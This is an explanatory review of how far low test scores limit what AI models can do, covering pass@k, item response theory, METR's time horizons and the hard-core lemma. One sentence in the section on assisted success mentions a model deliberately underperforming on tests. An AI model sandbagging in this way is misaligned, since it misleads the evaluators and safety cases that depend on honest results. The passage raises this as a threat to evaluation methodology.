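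Dragoi and colleagues object that any model with even a tiny chance of giving the right answer will reach a pass@k of 100% given enough attempts. In their example, a base model "solved" every question in a set of probability questions when it had 8,192 attempts at each. The set had only 30 different answers, so picking one at random 100 times would give a 97% chance of being right at least once. Multiple-choice questions are even easier to guess, since ten random guesses at a question with four options succeed 94% of the time. *INFUSER* (2026), which presents another training method, leaves purely multiple-choice tests out of its pass@k results for this reason. *Transformation-Augmented GRPO for Enhancing Exploration in Reasoning of Large Language Models* (2026) stops at 32 attempts, partly to limit the credit for flawed reasoning that happens to reach the right answer.

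Dragoi and colleagues propose an alternative, Cover@*τ*, which is the share of problems a model solves in at least a fraction *τ* of its attempts. They prove that pass@k is a weighted average of Cover@*τ* over all *τ*, with weight *k*(1 − *τ*)^(*k* − 1). At 256 attempts, about 95% of the weight falls on *τ* below 1.2%, so pass@256 depends mostly on whether a model ever solves a problem and hardly on how often.

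In their results on five mathematical tasks where the test problems differed from the training problems, the base model solved 14.9% of the problems at least a fifth of the time, but only 1.1% at least four fifths of the time. For the best trained model, the figures were 33.6% and 23.3%. Training therefore greatly increased the share of problems the model solved reliably, and reliable success is closer to what most people mean by a capability than occasional success is.

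*Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs* (Wen, Liu and colleagues, 2025) addresses lucky guesses by counting an attempt as a success only if both the written reasoning and the answer are correct. By this measure, a trained model with 32 billion weights stayed ahead of its base model at every number of attempts up to 1,024. A smaller language model judged the reasoning, and the researchers checked its reliability by hand. The result still depends on that judge's accuracy, and the judge might, for example, accept flawed reasoning more often when it is written in the trained model's style.

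Yue and colleagues anticipated the problem of guessing and have two good replies. First, they read the reasoning behind rare successes on school arithmetic problems and found at least one sound solution to 24 of 25 problems for the base model and 23 of 25 for the trained one. On harder contest problems, the figures were 5 of 6 and 4 of 6. These samples are small, but they show no sign that guessing helped the base model more. Second, the base model also overtook the trained one on programming problems, where a solution must pass a set of tests and a lucky guess is very unlikely to.

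So guessing probably explains the base models' lead on questions with few possible answers, but not all of their lead on other questions. More recent results suggest that the ceiling depends on the training method and the subject. The model trained in *INFUSER* stays ahead of its base model up to 128 attempts on four mathematics benchmarks, but on BIG-Bench Extra Hard the base model overtakes it at four attempts.

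*Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Cai, Fang and colleagues, 2026) explains why ordinary reinforcement learning struggles with the hardest problems. In a common version, the model writes a group of solutions to each problem, and each solution's influence on training is proportional to its reward minus the group's average. If every solution fails, all the rewards are zero, so the model learns nothing from that problem. With groups of eight, this happens 92% of the time when the success rate is 1%, and practically always when it is one in 100,000.

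To get around this, Cai and colleagues find problems that a model solves very rarely or not at all in 256 attempts. In each of three rounds, they train the model on a teacher's solutions to 20 of these problems, then return to reinforcement learning. For five small models, this raised the average pass@256 on three mathematics tests by 9.8 points over the base models, while ordinary reinforcement learning lowered it by 0.5. Failing a problem 256 times therefore didn't mean that a model would still be unable to solve it after a modest change in the training.

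Pass@k also depends on the prompt. To keep their comparison fair, Yue and colleagues gave the base models no worked examples, so the models often wrote badly formatted or nonsensical answers. With a few examples, they might have solved more problems at every number of attempts. Pass@256 can therefore be too high because of guesses or too low because of the prompt, and we can't detect either error from the score alone.

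A rare success is useful only if someone can recognise it. Lean checks proofs automatically, so if a model proves a conjecture once in three attempts, anyone willing to pay for the attempts can get the proof. A model that gives 100 different answers to a question nobody can check hasn't helped, even if one of them is correct. Pass@k scores both cases the same way because the tester can already mark the answers.

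### Does better help reveal an ability or add one?

Someone who takes low scores seriously might object to counting assisted successes at all. A language model connected to a chess program could beat a grandmaster, and a model trained on the answers to an exam could pass it, but in both cases the ability came from outside the model. If a good enough harness or enough training can produce any result, success with such help is weak evidence of what the model can do, and its failure without help might be the more accurate measure.

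The objection is right about those examples, but it doesn't fit the ARC-AGI-3 result well. The adapter mainly kept the reasoning Astra had already done, and it contained no rules or strategies for the games. People who play the games remember what they were thinking a moment ago, so a harness that discards a model's reasoning puts the model at a disadvantage the human testers didn't have.

Another check is to put a different model in the same harness. If the harness were responsible for the high scores, a weaker model should do nearly as well. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 38.3% on the public games with its reasoning preserved, while Astra scored between 96.7% and 99.9% with a similar setup on a different set of games. The comparison is rough because the games differed, but most of the gap must come from the models.

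It is harder to decide how to count results that a model gets with tools. ARC Prize also ran Astra in a harness named PRO-LONG, where it could write and run code. For a maze game with guards and patrols, Astra wrote one program to find routes, then others to handle combat and predict the patrols' movements. The computer did the searching, but Astra had worked out what to search for. ARC Prize treats these results as the combined performance of the model and its tools, since the human testers had no such tools. That is right for comparing Astra with people, but leaving out the tools would give a less accurate picture of what Astra could accomplish on a computer.

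Further training makes it hardest to tell whether a model already had an ability or has just gained it. Distillation can give a weaker model new abilities by training it on many solutions from a stronger one. The method of Cai and colleagues is an intermediate case, because the teacher provides solutions to only 20 problems in each round and the models improve on tests made of other problems. The solutions can't have supplied the answers to those tests, but they may have taught a general approach that the models lacked. Harding and Sharadin would count the result as a new model, but they would treat a large gain from very little training as indirect evidence about what the old one could do.

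A useful way to judge such cases is by how much information about the task the help had to contain. Preserving a model's own reasoning adds nothing about the task, a code interpreter adds a general tool, and a set of worked solutions adds knowledge of the subject. The more the help supplies, the weaker the case that the model already had the ability, and the stronger the original failure is as evidence that it didn't.

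An ability that comes from an added harness, tools or training isn't competence in Firestone's sense, but it counts for misuse, because an attacker with access to the weights can add these too. A safety case that relies on failed tests therefore depends on the assumption that outsiders won't find much better ways to help the model than the developer's own testers did. A model might also underperform deliberately, in which case its failures would be poor evidence of a limit, however favorable the test conditions were.

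## Can a statistical model turn low scores into a ceiling?

Even under the best possible test conditions, a model may fail a hard set and still do well on easier tasks. To infer a limit on anything else from low scores on hard items, a tester has to assume something about how the items are related. The simplest assumption is that all the items fall in a single order of difficulty, so that a model that fails one item will also fail every harder one. Heights in a high-jump competition work this way. A jumper who can't clear 1.5 metres won't clear 2 metres, but one who fails at 2 metres may clear 1.5 easily. Under this assumption, failing a hard set is less informative than failing an easy one, because it rules out success only on items that are harder still.

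Real test-takers are less consistent than this, and even a capable one sometimes misses an easy question. Item response theory, which Sung and her co-authors used to compare people with models, estimates the probability of a correct answer to each question instead of treating the result as certain, as the ladder does.

### The Rasch model

The simplest version bears the name of the Danish statistician Georg Rasch. It is the formula that Marro and his co-authors used for their contests between models. With *θ* now standing for the test-taker's ability and *b* for the item's difficulty, the chance of a correct answer is

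*P* = 1 / (1 + e^(−(*θ* − *b*))).

Only the gap between the two matters, so any test-taker has about a 2% chance on an item 4 units above their ability.

Statisticians usually estimate *θ* by choosing the value that makes the observed results most probable. If a model fails every item, the probability of that result is the product of 1 − *P* over all the items, which rises as *θ* falls. An ability of −5 therefore fits a score of zero better than −3 does, and −10 fits better still. The best estimate is minus infinity, although the results can still exclude high abilities.

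Near-zero scores also measure ability poorly. In this model, the information one item provides about *θ* equals *P*(1 − *P*), which peaks at 0.25 when the test-taker has an even chance of success and shrinks towards zero as success or failure becomes certain. For an AI model with an ability of 0, an item at *b* = 4 provides only about 0.018, so about 14 such items provide as much information as one item at *b* = 0.

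This is why Stanford AIMS Lab's *Application*, a textbook chapter on adversarial testing of AI systems, recommends adaptive testing, in which the tester picks each new item to be as informative as possible given the answers so far. The chapter also warns that a test of only very hard items may fail to tell weaker models apart.

### What does failing every item rule out?

A score of zero still puts an upper limit on ability. Suppose a model fails all 20 items on a test, and every item has a difficulty of *b* = 4. If the model's chance of passing each item is *P*, its chance of failing all 20 is (1 − *P*)²⁰, which drops below 5% once *P* passes about 14%. That success rate corresponds to an ability of about 2.2, so the tester can exclude any higher ability at the 5% level. But a model with an ability of 2.2 would still get about 90% of items right at *b* = 0.

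If the 20 failed items had been at *b* = 0, the tester could have excluded abilities above −1.8. A model at that level would succeed on only about 0.3% of items at *b* = 4.

| Difficulty of the 20 failed items | Abilities excluded | Highest success rate still possible at *b* = 0 | At *b* = 2 | At *b* = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | above −1.8 | 14% | 2% | 0.3% |
| 2 | above 0.2 | 54% | 14% | 2% |
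| 4 | above 2.2 | 90% | 54% | 14% |

The score and the number of items are the same in every row. Making the hard test longer lowers the ceiling only slowly. After 200 failures at *b* = 4, the model could still succeed on 45% of items at *b* = 0, and it would take about 1,000 failures at *b* = 4 to set as low a ceiling as 20 failures at *b* = 0. Someone who needs a ceiling would do better to give the model easier tasks of the same kind.

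Some statisticians get a finite estimate from a zero score by starting with a prior, an assumption about which abilities are plausible before the test. Suppose the prior is a bell curve centred on 0 with a standard deviation of 1. After 20 failures at *b* = 4, the most probable ability is about −0.3, compared with −2.1 after 20 failures at *b* = 0. The hard items barely move the estimate from 0, so a finite ability reported for a model that scored zero is hard to interpret without knowing the prior.

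### METR's time horizon

A tester can use tasks that range from trivial to very hard, instead of only hard ones. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, took this approach in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025). One reason was that benchmark builders often choose items that are harder for current models than for people, which biases comparisons between the two.

METR measures a task's difficulty by how long a skilled person needs to complete it. Contractors attempt most of the tasks under timed conditions, and METR takes the geometric mean of the successful times, according to *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, the web page where it tracks the results. The tasks, about 230 in all, are mainly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and take people from one second to more than 20 hours.

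Each model attempts each task several times, typically six or eight. METR then fits a curve that relates the chance of success to the human time *t*. It can be written as

*P* = 1 / (1 + (*t*/*h*)^*β*).

Here *h* is the model's 50% time horizon, the task length at which the curve predicts success half the time. The slope *β* determines how quickly success falls off as tasks get longer. METR chooses the *h* and *β* that make the model's results most probable. If every model had the same slope, this would be, apart from a change of units, the Rasch model with the logarithm of human time as the difficulty.

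The same curve gives horizons for other success rates. The 80% horizon is *h* × (1/4)^(1/*β*), which is far below the 50% horizon when the curve is flat.

A model that never succeeds has no finite horizon estimate, just as it has no finite ability estimate. *Notes on the Long Tasks METR paper, from a HCAST task contributor* describes a reanalysis that used only tasks METR had kept fully private. The reanalysis had to leave out versions of GPT-2, GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 because they had never succeeded on any of these tasks.

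To estimate the uncertainty in a horizon, METR randomly resamples its task families, tasks and attempts many times, so some appear more than once in a sample and others not at all. It refits the curve to each sample, and the middle 95% of the resulting horizons form the confidence interval.

### Why the upper limit loosens as models improve

METR (2026) published the first four intervals below in January, when it enlarged its set of tasks. A correction in March lowered the 50% horizons of recent models by up to 20%. Lee (2026), in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, read the last interval from METR's page in April.

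| Model | 50% time horizon | 95% interval | Upper limit divided by estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (March 2023 version) | 3.5 minutes | 1.6 to 6.9 minutes | 2.0 |
| o3 | 2.0 hours | 1.2 to 3.4 hours | 1.7 |
| GPT-5 | 3.6 hours | 2.0 to 8.0 hours | 2.2 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 5.3 hours | 2.8 to 12.2 hours | 2.3 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 12 hours | 5 to 66 hours | 5.5 |

The upper limit depends on how often the model fails long tasks. When a model fails most of them, nearly every redraw contains many of those failures, and the fitted curve drops below 50% within the range of task lengths. Opus 4.6 solved some of the hardest tasks, so some redraws contain few failures, and in those redraws the curve crosses 50% only far beyond the longest task. None of METR's tasks takes a person more than 30 hours, so an upper limit of 66 hours extrapolates to tasks more than twice as long as any the model attempted.

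Even the central estimate for Opus 4.6 implies that its success rate falls very gradually as tasks get longer. METR estimates its 80% horizon at about 1 hour 10 minutes, roughly a tenth of its 50% horizon. A curve through those two points still predicts success on about 37% of 30-hour tasks.

Adding longer tasks can restore a useful upper limit for a while. In January, METR increased the number of tasks estimated to take at least eight hours from 14 to 31. The upper limit for Opus 4.5 fell from 4.4 times its estimate to 2.3 times, although the estimate rose slightly.

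By May 2026 the larger task set was no longer enough. When METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, another Anthropic model, it put a notice on its page saying "Measurements above 16 hrs are unreliable with our current task suite". This is the opposite of the problem with a model that scores zero. When a model passes nearly every task, its successes set a firm lower bound on its ability, but the upper bound is loose because it has so few failures.

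METR has since extended its tests again. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues published an update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, on 20 November 2026. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that some of the new tasks would take people far longer than the original ones, so the 16-hour warning applies to the older set.

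The update also includes tasks that require judgement. METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff considered none of the designs useful. How low a ceiling this sets depends on how many designs the staff judged and whether the models could do easier versions of the task.

A time-horizon estimate can depend heavily on which tasks are included. In a March analysis, METR (2026) found that leaving out the publicly available tasks cut the estimate for Opus 4.6 from 11 hours 59 minutes to 7 hours 11 minutes. Most of the difference came from a handful of machine-learning tasks on which Opus 4.6 did much better than Opus 4.5. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on the public tasks, and METR suspects that the gap mainly reflects how sensitive the estimate is to a few tasks.

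*How to game the METR plot*, a critical essay, gives an example from a weaker model. Claude 3.7 Sonnet solved almost 60% of tasks lasting one to two hours, yet METR estimated its 50% horizon at 59 minutes. The model had solved none of the two-to-four-hour tasks, and these failures lowered the whole curve. If those tasks happened to share a feature that was difficult for the model, the estimate would be too low for other kinds of work.

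Easy tasks can also distort the estimated horizon. METR altered the Opus 4.6 data so that the model passed every task shorter than 15 minutes. Although this could only improve the model's results, its estimated horizon fell from 12 hours to 9. Failures on very short tasks flatten the fitted curve, so it falls to 50% at a longer task length. METR tried several other curves and found that they mostly lowered recent estimates but kept them within the wide intervals. The intervals therefore deserve more attention than the estimates, and METR (2026) gives much the same advice in a post about the method's limitations. Its author had no idea whether the true horizon of Opus 4.5 was 3.5 hours or 6.5.

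### Do AI models climb a single ladder?

All these ceilings depend on how well the statistical model describes AI models. In the worked example, the tester knew that the hard items had a difficulty of 4. In practice, testers have to estimate the difficulty, often from other systems' results. If all those systems failed an item, the best estimate of its difficulty is infinite, for the same reason that a score of zero gives an ability of minus infinity. So if a hard set contains only items that all the screening models failed, testers can't use those models' results to place it on the scale.

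METR avoids this problem by using human times, but these are least certain for the long tasks, which matter most to an upper limit. In January, METR had measured times for only 5 of its 31 long tasks and estimated the rest. It later calculated that about 80% of such estimates fall within a factor of four of the true length. *Notes on the Long Tasks METR paper*, written by a task contributor, reports that the data gave 18 hours for the easy version of the contributor's own task and 10 hours for the hard version.

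Errors like these also push the ceiling up. When length estimates are noisy, some tasks rank among the longest because someone overestimated their length, just as some items enter a hard set because a model was unlucky. METR roughly estimates that correcting for this could lower the horizon of Opus 4.6 by 25 to 40%, but stresses that the size of the correction is very uncertain.

The Rasch model also assumes that the chance of success rises equally steeply with ability on every item. A common extension gives each item its own slope *a*, so that the gap *θ* − *b* becomes *a*(*θ* − *b*). Suppose the 20 failed items at *b* = 4 have a slope of 2 instead of 1. The failures then exclude only abilities above 3.1, and the AI model could get up to 96% of ordinary items (*b* = 0) right. With a slope of 0.5, the failures exclude abilities above about 0.4, and the AI model could get at most 59% of ordinary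 items right. A tester who has seen only failures cannot tell which slope is right.

METR has tested part of this assumption. It usually gives each AI model its own slope, but a single slope for all models best predicted results on task families left out of the fitting, which supports equal slopes across models. METR has not yet fitted separate slopes for individual tasks, which is the variation that matters in the example.

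The assumption that failures are statistically independent is harder to defend. If all 20 items need a file that the harness can't open, the 20 failures provide only as much evidence as one. A single failure at *b* = 4 excludes only abilities above 6.9, and a model at that level would get 95% of those items right once the file opened. METR guards against this by giving less weight to each task in a large family of similar tasks, and by resampling whole families when it calculates its confidence intervals.

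Repeated attempts at one task are also far from independent evidence about tasks of that length. METR put GPT-5's horizon at about 2 hours 17 minutes on its original set of tasks. On tasks that take people 90 minutes to three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on about a third, and had mixed results on the rest. If it had a 50% chance of success on every attempt, six attempts at a task would all have had the same result only about 3% of the time. Tasks that take people a similar time evidently vary in difficulty for GPT-5, so ten failures on one task are weak evidence that it will fail the next.

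It also means the 50% horizon isn't an upper limit on what a model can do. GPT-5 could reliably do many tasks of that length, and the average success rate doesn't identify which ones.

The assumption of one dimension of ability may be the weakest. The Stanford AIMS Lab chapter describes a model with two abilities, one for ordinary questions and one for adversarial questions:

*P* = 1 / (1 + e^(−(*a*₁*θ*₁ + *a*₂*θ*₂ − *b*))).

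Suppose the 20 failed items at *b* = 4 draw equally on both abilities (*a*₁ = *a*₂ = 1). The failures limit only the sum *θ*₁ + *θ*₂, which must be below about 2.2. A model with an ability of *θ*₁ = 5 on ordinary questions and *θ*₂ = −3 on adversarial ones fits the results. It would succeed on 73% of ordinary questions that depend only on *θ*₁, even at *b* = 4. Stanford AIMS Lab notes that adversarial filtering can produce items on which these two abilities diverge sharply.

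In METR's own comparisons, time horizons for mathematics are fairly similar to those for software, but horizons for tasks that involve using a computer by looking at the screen are 40 to 100 times shorter, partly because models perceive images poorly. Not every measure of human effort predicts how often models succeed. On SWE-Lancer, a benchmark of paid software jobs, OpenAI found that a job's price did not correlate with a model's success rate, although the price ought to reflect the hours an engineer would need. METR's author doesn't know why.

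### From one environment to another

Wu, Sima and Szpankowski (2026), in *Certifying Capabilities from Finite Tests*, prove how much testing is necessary when nothing connects a model's performance in different settings. They call each source of questions, such as law exams or bug reports, an environment. The tester wants to know the model's error rate in each of *m* environments to within *ε*, and can choose the questions in any order, including in response to earlier results.

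For unrelated environments, the number of questions must grow in proportion to *m*/*ε*², so no method does much better than testing each environment separately. With a margin of 5 percentage points, 1/*ε*² is 400, so 100 environments would take on the order of 40,000 questions (the theorem leaves out a constant factor). Halving the margin would quadruple the number of questions.

In the proof, each environment contains one question, which the tester can ask repeatedly. For each question, a coin toss decides whether the model is wrong slightly more than half the time or slightly less. The tosses are independent, so even perfect knowledge of 99 environments doesn't help the tester predict the result in the hundredth. To find out whether the model is wrong more or less than half the time there, the tester needs about 1/*ε*² attempts in that environment.

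Wu and colleagues point out that the same bound applies if the tester wants only the error rate in the worst environment. By symmetry, it also applies to the error rate in the best environment, which the tester needs to put a ceiling on the model's performance. Different wordings of a prompt can count as environments too, so failure with one wording doesn't guarantee failure with the others unless something links them.

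Testing gets much cheaper when the environments contain many of the same questions in different proportions. The tester can then draw questions from one common mixture and reweight the results. A question that is twice as common in law exams as in the mixture counts double towards the law score. The number of questions needed is then at most in proportion to

(1 + *V*) × log(*m*/*δ*) / *ε*²,

where *δ* is the accepted chance that any of the estimates misses its margin. *V*, the χ²-radius, measures how far the environments are from the best common mixture. It is 0 when they are all identical and *m* − 1 when they share no questions, in which case the saving disappears. With 100 environments, a *V* of 1 and a *δ* of 5%, the formula gives about 6,000 instead of 40,000, again ignoring constants.

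The theorem for unrelated environments allows for any model, including one whose abilities in different fields are unrelated. Real models that do well in one field often do well in others. Using a single ability *θ* assumes this link, and can greatly reduce the testing required if the assumption is true. But testers have to measure the link before relying on it. Someone who knew only a model's horizon on visual computer tasks, and assumed that software belonged on the same difficulty scale, would have set the ceiling for software 40 to 100 times too low.

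## Is there a set of items that is hard for every system of limited size?

A set of items that one model fails may be easy for another, so one model's failure does not set a ceiling for all models. A result from theoretical computer science, the hard-core lemma, seems to solve this problem. Russell Impagliazzo proved in 1995 that, under certain assumptions, there is a single fixed set of inputs on which every system below a given size does barely better than guessing. This is the strongest formal argument for a universally hard test set.

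### What the lemma guarantees

In the lemma, every item is a string of *n* bits (zeros and ones) with a yes-or-no answer. A function *f* gives the correct answer to each of the 2ⁿ possible items. The systems are circuits. A circuit of size *s* is a fixed computation built from *s* logic gates, each of which turns two bits into one. The density of a set is the fraction of all possible items that it contains.

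Kumar (2025), in *Most Juntas Saturate the Hardcore Lemma*, gives the version of the lemma that loses the least circuit size. Suppose that every circuit of size *s* gets at least a fraction *δ* of the items wrong. Then for any margin *γ*, there is a set *H*, with a density proportional to *δ*, on which no circuit of size

*s* × *γ*² / log₂(1/*δ*)

is right more than a fraction ½ + *γ* of the time. (The formula leaves out a constant factor.) *H* is the hard-core set.

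This is surprising because the assumption doesn't specify which items each circuit fails on. If *δ* is 1%, different circuits may fail on different 1% sets, as Blanc, Hayderi and colleagues (2024) point out in *The sample complexity of smooth boosting and the tightness of the hardcore theorem*. The lemma still gives one set that is hard for all the smaller circuits.

Thomas Holenstein later showed that *H* can have a density of 2*δ*, but with a greater loss in circuit size. Casacuberta, Dwork and Vadhan explain in *Complexity-Theoretic Implications of Multicalibration* (2024) why *H* cannot be larger in general. A circuit that guesses on a set of density 2*δ* gets half of it wrong, which already accounts for an overall error rate of *δ*.

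### Three systems that fail on different items

Suppose three 1,000-gate circuits each get 1% of the items wrong, and no two get the same item wrong. Then at least two circuits are right on each item, so the majority vote of the three is always right.

No set of items can be hard for all three circuits. No two circuits get the same item wrong, so their three error rates on any set add up to at most 100%. At least one circuit must therefore be right on two thirds or more of the set.

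This doesn't contradict the lemma, because the vote is itself a circuit. Four gates are enough to take a majority of three bits, so a circuit of 3,004 gates makes no errors, and the lemma's assumption is false for circuits of that size. To apply the lemma to 1,000-gate circuits, we would have to know that much larger circuits, including any that combine the small ones, also get 1% of the items wrong.

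By analogy, we can't conclude that a universally hard set exists just because each of several AI models fails often. We would also have to show that no combination of the models does well. A simple vote may do poorly even when another combination would do well. When 15 models were tested on Colombian law, their majority vote was less accurate than the best single model. But on nearly every question at least one model was right, so a system that picked the right model for each question could have done much better.

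### The proof as a game

A proof by Noam Nisan treats the search for *H* as a game between two players. The first player chooses a set of items with density *δ*/2, and the second chooses a small circuit. The score is the share of the chosen items that the circuit gets right, which the first player tries to minimize and the second tries to maximize. Both may choose at random, with any probabilities.

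John von Neumann's minimax theorem shows that it doesn't matter which player announces their probabilities first. The game therefore has a single value. The item player can keep the average score from rising above this value, and the circuit player can keep it from falling below.

If the value is at most ½ + *γ*, the item player can draw items at random so that no small circuit scores higher than that. This is almost the hard-core set, except that some items may come up more often than others. To get an ordinary set, we can include each item with a probability proportional to how often it comes up. There are so many items, and so few small circuits by comparison, that some set chosen this way will be about as hard for every small circuit.

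If the value is greater than ½ + *γ*, the circuit player has a random mixture of small circuits that scores above ½ + *γ* on every set of density *δ*/2. A circuit drawn from this mixture may still get some items right with a probability of only ½ + *γ* or less. Those items must make up less than *δ*/2 of all items, because otherwise the item player could choose a set of density *δ*/2 containing only them, and the mixture would score at most ½ + *γ* on that set.

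On the other items, each circuit drawn from the mixture is right with probability above ½ + *γ*. If we draw *t* circuits and take a majority vote, the vote is wrong on any one of these items with probability at most e^(−2*γ*²*t*). With *γ* = 0.1, this bound is 0.5% for 265 circuits. So some group of 265 circuits gets no more than 0.5% of these items wrong. If *δ* is 1%, the total error stays below 1% even if the vote is also wrong on every stubborn item.

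But the vote is a circuit too, roughly 265 times as large as each of its members. If *s* is at least the size of the vote, the lemma's assumption rules out such a circuit, so the value of the game can't be greater than ½ + *γ* and a hard-core set must exist.

### The loss of size

The lemma gives up circuit size because the proof has to build a large circuit from many small ones. With *δ* = 1% and *γ* = 0.1, the general formula gives a loss of about 660 times, which agrees with the 265 above apart from the missing constant. The loss grows quickly as we ask for a harder set. Suppose every circuit of a billion gates gets at least 1% of the items wrong:

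| Highest accuracy on the hard-core set | Loss of size | Circuits covered |
|---|---|---|
| 60% (*γ* = 0.1) | about 660 times | up to 1.5 million gates |
| 55% (*γ* = 0.05) | about 2,700 times | up to 380,000 gates |
| 51% (*γ* = 0.01) | about 66,000 times | up to 15,000 gates |

For years, it was unclear whether the loss was unavoidable or just a weakness of the known proofs. Blanc and colleagues settled much of this question by showing that for some functions, no proof could avoid the factor of *γ*².

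The argument starts with elections. Each item is a complete list of votes from *k* voters, and the answer is the winner. A system that sees only half the votes names the winner less than 80% of the time, so the task is moderately hard for such systems. But in any large set of elections, at least one vote helps predict the winner. In any election, more than half the voters chose the winner, usually by a margin of around √*k* votes. So in any set that contains a fixed share of all possible elections, at least one voter agrees with the winner slightly more than half the time, by about 1/√*k*.

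With 10,000 voters, that advantage is about one percentage point, ignoring constant factors. A system that reads one vote therefore beats guessing by about that much on any large set, while a system that reads 5,000 votes still makes many errors overall. The ratio between the two vote counts is about *γ*², as in the lemma. Blanc and colleagues then replace each vote with the output of a function that takes many gates to compute, which extends the result to systems whose size is measured in gates.

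Kumar gives a much shorter proof that covers a wider range of cases. It uses a random function, which is a long table of coin flips. There are far more such tables than small circuits, so most of the tables are hard for every small circuit to reproduce accurately. But suppose we divide a table into blocks of 100 entries and store only the more common answer in each block. Chance alone makes most blocks slightly uneven, so the stored answer is right about 54% of the time, and the stored table is 100 times shorter than the original. To double the advantage over guessing from 4 to 8 points, we would need blocks of 25 and a stored table four times as long. As in the lemma, the size needed grows with the square of the advantage.

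An adversary could choose *H* to balance the two answers in every block. Kumar avoids this by first scrambling the answers with a pattern that a small circuit can generate, which makes enough of the blocks uneven again. Exactly how the loss depends on *δ* is still an open question.

### The connection with boosting

The vote in Nisan's proof resembles boosting, a machine-learning technique that combines many weak predictors into an accurate one. A boosting algorithm finds a predictor that does slightly better than guessing, increases the weight of the examples that predictor got wrong, and repeats this with the new weights. It then combines the predictors' outputs by a vote.

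Adam Klivans and Rocco Servedio noticed that this procedure can prove the hard-core lemma. If at some stage no small circuit beats guessing by *γ*, the booster's weights at that stage describe a hard-core distribution. If there is no such stage, the final vote is accurate, which contradicts the lemma's assumption. The booster must be "smooth", meaning it never puts too much weight on any one example. Otherwise, the hard set could shrink to a handful of items.

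Blanc and colleagues also describe a practical reason for smoothness. AdaBoost, a popular booster that isn't smooth, does poorly on noisy data, and one explanation is that it can concentrate its weight on a few examples that may be noisy. Builders who filter a benchmark repeatedly face a similar risk, since mislabelled items tend to survive every round. They also stop when a few existing models fail, whereas the proof stops only when no small circuit can beat guessing.

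### Other systems, and more than two answers

*Universal Hardness From Masking Channels* (Gopalan, Prabhakaran and Tankala, 2026) restates the lemma for any class of predictors, such as all machine-learning models with a given architecture. Either some average of about log(1/*δ*)/*γ*² predictors from the class, with a suitable cutoff, gets at least a fraction 1 − *δ* of the items right, or there is a hard-core weighting of the items on which no single predictor in the class does much better than guessing. Using this version doesn't require translating a model into gates, but it still requires ruling out combinations of predictors.

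The paper's main new idea is to corrupt the answers instead of selecting items. Suppose *H* contains 2% of the items. If we keep the answers on *H* and replace all the others with coin flips, 49% of all the answers will be wrong on average, and no predictor in the class will be able to distinguish the result from pure noise. For a function that the class can already compute, we would have to corrupt 50% of the answers to hide the pattern. Harder functions need less noise. Gopalan and colleagues prove an exact version of this relationship for many ways of measuring error, and show that a single scheme for adding noise can be nearly optimal for a wide range of them.

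Gopalan and colleagues' results for questions with more than two answers show that a hard four-option test need not contain a large subset on which every model is reduced to guessing among all four options. A model that can always eliminate one wrong option but has no idea about the other three gets two thirds of the items wrong. That is a high error rate, but the model still scores a third on average on any subset, while guessing among all four options would score a quarter.

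One of the proven replacements concerns a false answer key. If each item has *k* options and the predictors, including suitable combinations of them, get at least a fraction *δ* of the items wrong, then there is a false key that no predictor in the class can distinguish from the true one. The two keys differ on at least *kδ*/(*k* − 1) of the items on average. With four options and an error rate of 30%, that would be at least 40% of the items.

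Casacuberta and colleagues remove the assumption that the function is hard. They show that for any yes-or-no function, a fairly simple circuit can divide the items into a small number of groups such that each large enough group may contain its own hard-core set. If 90% of the answers in a group are yes, at least 20% of that group is hard-core, but if all the answers are the same, the guaranteed size is zero. We therefore can't use this version to show that a function is hard unless we know how mixed the answers are within the groups.

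### A separate hard set for each algorithm

The hard-core lemma gives a single set of items that is hard for all small circuits. *If NP Languages Are Hard on the Worst-Case* (Gutfreund, Shaltiel and Ta-Shma, 2007) gives a different source of hard items for each algorithm, but also shows how to generate them.

The theorem concerns the satisfiability problem, or SAT. Each item is a logical formula, and the question is whether some choice of true or false for its variables makes the formula true. For example, "*x* or *y*, but not both" is satisfiable, while "*x* and not *x*" isn't. Most researchers believe that no efficient algorithm answers every such question correctly, where "efficient" means that the running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the formula's length. The theorem assumes they are right, but nobody has proved it.

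Given that assumption, every efficient algorithm for SAT has its own efficient generator of formulas on which it often errs. For algorithms that don't use randomness, the error rate is at least one in six, at infinitely many formula lengths. For randomized algorithms, the original result gives about 3%. Vereshchagin (2011), in *An improving on Gutfreund, Shaltiel, and Ta-Shma's paper*, raised this to nearly a third, under slightly different rules about formula length. Random guessing would be wrong half the time, so this is still a weaker kind of hardness than a hard-core set has.

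The proof uses the algorithm to find its own mistakes. For an algorithm *B* without randomness, it goes like this:

1. We use *B* to search for a solution. If *B* answers yes to a formula, we set its first variable to false and then to true, and run *B* on both versions. If one of them gets a yes, we continue with that one. If *B* answered yes to the original formula but no to both versions, at least one of those three answers is wrong. If the search reaches the last variable, we can check directly whether the solution works.
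2. We write down the statement "there is a satisfiable formula of length *n* for which this search finds no solution". Someone who had such a formula and its solution could check the statement quickly, so a standard method can translate it into a SAT formula. We'll refer to this formula as Φ.
3. We run the search on Φ. If SAT is hard, there are infinitely many lengths *n* for which the statement is true and Φ is satisfiable. If *B* answers no to Φ, it is wrong about Φ. If *B* contradicts itself during the search, we have found an error. If the search succeeds, the solution to Φ spells out a satisfiable formula on which the search fails, and running the search on that formula reveals an error by *B*.

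Whichever of these happens, the procedure produces at most three formulas, and *B* is wrong about at least one of them.

The procedure resembles adversarial data collection, in which people write new questions until a model fails. Both methods need access to the target system, and both produce items aimed at that system, which another system may get right. But people can run out of time or ideas before they find an error, while the procedure is certain to find one at the lengths where the search fails. People can work from a model's answers alone, whereas the procedure needs the algorithm's code. Albert Atserias later proved a version for small circuits that needs only the circuits' answers.

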